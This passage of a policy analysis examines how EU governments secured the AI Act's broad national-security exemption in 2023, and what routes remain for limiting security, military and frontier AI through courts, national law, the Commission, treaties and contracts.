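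The Act excludes AI systems by purpose, so the exclusion also covers a product that a company sells to an intelligence service. This could matter in court, because if the Act had only protected a state's competence over national security, a judge would still have had to decide how far that competence reaches. The 2020 telecoms judgments would then have helped anyone arguing that the company must comply.

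It isn't clear when the words came back. The negotiators may have agreed on them on the Friday night, with the press release giving a loose summary. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, said the next day that some articles still had no agreed text (Hendrix 2023, *Europe Advances Its AI Act*). Or officials may have restored the words in January, when they were aligning the recitals with the articles. In a note of 26 January 2024, the Council of the EU said only that the article had been "fine tuned" to match other recent laws, and that the recital was unchanged from the Council's own position. Coreper approved the text on 2 February, with few last-minute changes, according to a source in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. Either way, Parliament ended up with much of what it had refused in November. A source on its side told Maggiore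 and her colleagues, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

### Why did the Council prevail?

The power to block the Act is probably the most important explanation, but it's incomplete because Parliament had that power too. It also matters which side would have minded more if the Act had failed. French and German ministers had said that week that the text wasn't ready, which Bertuzzi took as a sign that they would rather have no law. Parliament's negotiators had spent two years on it and badly wanted a result.

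The Treaty gave the governments a respectable argument for the national-security exemption, though not for the police exceptions. They don't seem to have trusted this argument completely. In its November note, Spain called it "imperative to spell out this exception", since doubts might persist about what national security covers. Bertuzzi suggests another motive, that national courts could apply an exemption written into the Act without involving the EU's Court of Justice. This seems overstated, because that Court also has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

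Time pressure weakened Parliament's threat to walk away. Spain wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024, which were expected to strengthen the far right, and before Hungary took over the Council presidency in July. But the Council had wanted the exemption since 2021, when there was no hurry, and a delay might have left the groups with a less friendly Parliament.

Secrecy restricted what the groups could learn about the negotiations. The Council negotiated behind closed doors and marked its notes for limited distribution. ECNL had written the amendments, but its *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* still had to cite "media reports" for the governments' pressure. The groups had known about the clause since 2021, however, and Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section* named France as the leader of the campaign for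 it during the talks. The secrecy mainly hid which other governments supported France and which compromises were available. A Swedish or Finnish campaigner could have used that information at home in 2023, but Maggiore and her colleagues published the list of countries in January 2025, when the law was already in force.

Parliament's own reluctance accounts for some of the gaps in the Act's border rules that Access Now criticised. Parliament had asked for tools that forecast migration to be classed as high-risk, not banned. Spain proposed dropping that request, arguing that the effect on fundamental rights "appears to be negligible". Reluctance can't explain the national-security exemption, because Parliament resisted it until the end.

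The Commission proposed the AI Act as a product-safety law, based on the EU's powers over the single market and data protection. Those powers suit rules on what companies sell better than rules on what an intelligence service does, which probably made the exemption easier to defend. But the Act also restricts how police use live face recognition, so its form did not rule out limits on the state.

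### Was security the limit?

A simple reading is that the groups could win anything except limits on security bodies. The emotion-recognition ban and the public register support this reading, since both passed for civilian bodies but not for the police.

The Council seems to have accepted the impact assessment partly in exchange for the police exceptions. Its own position had not included a duty to carry one out. Spain told the ambassadors in November that including "some form" of it was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament, and that it was closely linked to the bans and the law-enforcement exceptions. This is the best evidence for the groups' claim that they won the assessment, although Parliament did the bargaining. Spain promised a version that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with".

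The groups also failed to stop the filter in Article 6(3), which lets providers judge their own listed systems not to be high-risk. The filter mostly benefits companies, and its supporters didn't need a security argument to get it. The Council's 2022 position had added what IAPP's *A view from Brussels* calls a "horizontal layer" to the high-risk classification, to avoid catching systems that pose little risk. Parliament then wrote its own filter, so the groups had no ally in the negotiations on this point. The UN's human-rights chief objected, and Parliament's own legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies". The negotiators agreed on the mechanism on 24 October, six weeks before the final deal. Access Now blames lobbying by industry and governments.

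Industry didn't always win either. France, Germany and Italy wanted voluntary codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose AI models, partly to protect companies such as France's Mistral AI. According to Agence Europe, Parliament's approach to these models seems to have prevailed in the first session of the last trilogue, before the Council gained the advantage on security in the second. Parliament and the Council appear to have traded one issue for the other, though the only evidence is the order of events.

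Bertuzzi told Hendrix that "the bigger lobbyists in Brussels are not companies, they are national governments". Those governments could accept less than they wanted on general-purpose models, where they were representing domestic companies, but on policing and intelligence they were negotiating rules for their own agencies.

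## Which routes remain for limits on security, military and frontier AI?

Since the AI Act passed, advocates have looked for ways around Article 2(3) through national courts, the Council of Europe, national law and the Commission's power to enforce the Act. The clearest win came in a court case about electricity bills.

Since 2017, Spain has used a program called BOSCO to decide who gets help paying for electricity. Civio, a Spanish civil-society organisation, asked for the program's source code in 2018, and the government refused on national-security grounds. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument and ordered the government to give access to the code, as Ashwin Prabu and Marlena Wisniak of ECNL recount in Tech Policy Press.

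The ruling is a useful precedent because the judges examined the security claim instead of accepting it. But a benefits calculator is a very weak candidate for a state secret, and the case concerned access to code, not the AI Act. The case also took seven years. In Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, the government gave the same reason for refusing the national equality commissioner access to a social-services algorithm.

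Prabu and Wisniak want courts to hold governments to the conditions in the EU Court's telecoms rulings, including approval by a judge, time limits and a threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". They concede it's an open question whether those rulings extend to AI.

### A handbook and a national plan

The Council of Europe's AI convention doesn't require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence. Its security exemption is softer than the EU's because those activities are still expected to respect international human-rights law.

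ECNL then worked on a handbook on AI and human rights that a committee of the same organisation was preparing. According to its *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation*, ECNL helped to shape the chapter on law enforcement and public security, and the adopted text includes its recommendations. ECNL calls the handbook the first policy framework to address the national-security loophole. The handbook can't bind an intelligence service, but it could help a judge or an ombudsman who has to apply the European Convention on Human Rights to an unfamiliar AI system.

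National law could go further. If national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, as the Treaty argument holds, then each state is free to regulate it. The Act also expressly allows member states to adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification.

Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian affiliate of EDRi, has tried to use this freedom. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), it asks Slovenia's government to:

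- define narrowly when AI use counts as national security and when it counts as police work;
- restrict police and migration uses more tightly than the Act does, and pass no new laws that let authorities avoid its transparency duties;
- write a clear approval procedure for identifying people from recordings, including what happens after a refusal;
- list all public-sector AI in a public register, security systems included, and suspend any system that violates rights.

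The definition looks the most achievable, since it would not restrict any particular tool and the police would also benefit from a clear boundary. A confidential register open to a parliamentary committee or a judge might be more realistic than a public register of intelligence systems. These were still proposals in November 2025, and a win in Slovenia would cover only a country of about two million people.

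### Hungary and the Commission

Hungary gave the Commission an early chance to enforce the Act against a police force. In March 2025 its parliament amended the laws on assemblies, petty offences and face recognition, as EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) describes. The changes let the authorities ban Pride marches and fine attendees up to €500. They also allowed face recognition against anyone suspected of a petty offence, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal and would be the Act's "first big test".

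A spokesperson first said the Commission would not hesitate to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. By May the Commission was more guarded, saying that legality would depend on whether the police identified people live or from recordings, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

The Act's ban covers only live identification, and the rule against untargeted searches of recordings is one of the high-risk duties that don't apply until December 2027. Police who film a march and run the faces through a database the next day may therefore not be breaching the AI Act yet, though data-protection law still applies to them.

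Before a banned Pride march in Pécs in October 2025, ECNL warned in *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* that police could use the Hungarian system to identify participants in real time and investigate them on the spot. With two other organisations, it asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure, which can bring a member state before the EU's Court of Justice. The American digital-rights group EFF wrote in 2025 that the Commission had yet to respond to an earlier appeal, and ECNL was still asking the Commission to act in February 2026.

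Hungarian voters achieved more than the Commission did. Viktor Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election, and on 27 June the police let Budapest Pride go ahead, although the law behind the previous year's ban was still in force. According to *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026), a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union suspected that the change of government was the reason.

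The Court of Justice ruled on 21 April that Hungary's "child protection" law, which restricted material about sexual and gender diversity, violated EU law. Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) reported that the new parliament removed the offending provisions on 13 October. The vote was 139 to 51, according to EUalive's *Hungary’s Magyar dismantles Orbán’s anti-LGBTQ+ law*.

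The ban on Pride marches relied on that law, so it has probably lost its basis. The face-recognition rules are in a different law. In June, Amnesty's Hungarian section and five other organisations asked the government to restore that law's older version and consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). EUalive's account of the October vote mentions no such change. Unless parliament has changed that law separately, police can still use face recognition for offences as minor as jaywalking.

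Hungary had not invoked national security here, according to Prabu and Wisniak. A narrower Article 2(3) would therefore have made no difference. The ban had fairly demanding conditions, the government openly planned to ignore them, and the groups had the support of a sympathetic member of Parliament, but the groups still couldn't get the Commission to move quickly. Limits on security agencies would probably be even harder to enforce, since the agencies' work is secret.

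### Why the groups didn't want the Act reopened

Lawmakers could have changed the exemption through the AI omnibus, but they left it as it was. The text that Parliament approved on 16 June 2026, reproduced in a note by the Council of the EU, amends the parts of Article 2 on product-safety law and data protection, but not the exemption in Article 2(3).

The omnibus mostly delayed existing duties. It moved those for systems in listed sensitive areas, such as policing and hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Providers of generative systems already on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as artificial.

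Unfinished technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for high-risk AI only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The other standards are still in development, so a request for another delay wouldn't be surprising.

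Lawmakers also added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A provider breaks the rule if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it by making such material on purpose. The ban still allows authorities to generate child sexual abuse material for criminal investigations where national law permits.

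This ban shows that reopening the Act could produce a new protection within months. But it mainly restricts app makers and abusive users, whom no interior ministry had a reason to defend. An attempt to narrow Article 2(3) would have faced opposition from the same governments that insisted on that exemption in 2023.

In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, sent just before the omnibus trilogues, 40 signatories including EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty and ECNL asked lawmakers to reject the whole proposal. They objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and hadn't consulted the public properly. They also thought the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's positions would all weaken the law, partly by making it harder for equality bodies and similar authorities to get documents directly from companies and public institutions. More than 133 organisations and experts had already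 asked the Commission not to reopen the Act.

The letter doesn't mention the national-security exemption, probably because the coalition expected to lose ground and so didn't ask for more. There was also pressure for less regulation. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and that the omnibus made only cosmetic changes. If this view gains support, the next revision will also be about cutting duties.

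### How far does the case carry over to military AI?

The campaign over the AI Act's national-security exemption is poor evidence that limits on military AI can't be won, because nobody in it seriously tried to win them. ECNL asked lawmakers only to clarify the military exclusion, and the groups' joint analysis of the final law didn't discuss it.

The EU already has one such limit, in the 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund. The regulation bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. The ban covers only projects funded by the EU, and it makes an exception for defensive countermeasures. But it shows that the EU can put conditions on military AI that it pays for, and that the Treaty argument is weaker against a funding rule than against a general law.

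A ban on the weapons themselves would have to come from elsewhere. The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. A single government can therefore block an agreement, whereas blocking the AI Act in the Council of the EU would have needed at least four. The expert group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of a possible instrument, and it left open whether that instrument should be a binding treaty. The talks also have no elected parliament, the institution through which campaigners made most of their gains in Brussels.

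Opponents of landmines faced the same problem in the 1990s, so willing governments left the consensus forum and negotiated their own treaty, signed in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could set a standard for its members, but it would probably start without the countries whose weapons matter most.

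A supplier can also set limits by contract. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. A contract can restrict what an army does with a product, which Article 2(3) prevents the AI Act from doing. But this route is fragile, because even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect only its own right to refuse, and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor that allows these uses. Contract limits seem most useful as a stopgap, or if all the leading suppliers adopt the same ones.

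### Frontier models before and after release

The Act's wording leaves more room to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, than the campaign's record suggests. Suppose a company sells such a model throughout the EU and a defence ministry builds it into a targeting tool. Article 2(3) exempts the tool but not the model, because the exemption covers only AI systems. The company still has to document the model. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce that risk, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

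A model supplied only to the ministry is a harder case. Read literally, Article 2(3) doesn't exempt it either. But under the same paragraph, the Act does not affect member states' competences over national security, and a government could argue that making a company report on a secret model would affect them. It could also argue that a model trained for a few military tasks isn't general-purpose. The literal reading seems better, though a company would be taking a risk by relying on it against its own defence ministry.

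Article 2(8) may matter more than Article 2(3) to people who worry about theft of a model or about what it might do inside the laboratory. It exempts research, testing and development on both systems and models before they go on the market or into service, whoever the customer is, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some duties still apply to models intended for the EU market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, and the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from development. But if a company keeps a model for its own research, or supplies it only to a government outside the EU, the Act does little to constrain it.

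Governments will probably seek wider exemptions as they come to treat frontier models as security assets. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy treated these models mainly as industrial products. Prabu and Wisniak now point to France's new institute for assessing and securing AI as a sign that governments are linking AI development to national security.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is an early example of a law written for frontier models that includes a carve-out. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and developers may redact what they publish to protect national security. Neither provision exempts a model from the law just because a military buys it. Both are much narrower than Article 2(3), which suggests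 that the EU's exemption did not have to be so broad.

### What should campaigners do?

ECNL has made four recommendations, in Prabu and Wisniak's article:

- Work with investigative journalists to find out which security systems exist, who built them, what data they use and which authority oversees them.
- Take cases to court, both to enforce the EU Court's conditions and to challenge false uses of the national-security label.
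- Talk to intelligence services, counterterrorism agencies and technology companies to learn how they think.
- Build coalitions across borders to share information and methods.

The third route is the least comfortable for a civil-liberties group and may be the most neglected. The European AI & Society Fund found the Council hard to reach in Brussels, but the national officials who write its members' instructions may be easier to reach in their own capitals.

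The rest of the advice is inference from the negotiations, and neither organisation has endorsed it. Campaigners should start by lobbying national governments, before a common position is settled. ECNL proposed its amendments only after the national-security exemption was already in the Council's draft. On a future law, campaigners would have to start with defence and interior ministries while the proposal is still being prepared.

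Advocates should also bring a fallback text that a government could accept if it refuses to delete an exemption. The text could require an agency to record why a use counts as national security, show that record to an independent body with security clearance, and renew the claim every year or two. None of this would reveal an operation to the public. It would also have addressed the coalition's complaint that countries lack procedures for checking whether a claimed threat is real.

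For frontier AI, the most valuable wording to protect may be the word "systems" in the defence exemption. If a later draft extends the exemption to "systems and models", a developer could escape safety testing by finding a military customer. Campaigners who watch only the list of bans would probably miss such a small change.

### Is a carve-out the price of any law?

There's a good case for accepting the national-security exemption. The nine governments that backed it in 2022 had enough votes to block the Act. Without the Act, Europeans might have no ban on emotion recognition at work, no duties for general-purpose models and no law that could be amended to ban sexual deepfakes. Security agencies would be as free as they are now. On this view, campaigners who insist on everything risk losing the parts that would help most people, and they could instead accept the exemption now and contest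 it once the law has been shown to work.

The record supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Governments would almost certainly have insisted on some protection for national security. But the package the Council put forward during the final talks contained a narrower exemption than the law does, so its scope was still negotiable. The first revision of the Act left the exemption unchanged, while the groups that most wanted to change it were busy defending the Act's other provisions. Campaigners who accept an exemption should therefore assume that it will last.

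Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on how much of the danger the exemption covers. A security exemption excludes little of the AI used in welfare offices and workplaces, but it excludes all military AI, so a general AI law with such a clause is no substitute for a treaty or funding conditions. Frontier models fall in between. Exempting military uses of a model may be tolerable if the developer must still test and secure the model itself. Exempting the model would be a bad bargain, because a ministry and the public can use the same weights, and a dangerous flaw would be present in both uses.
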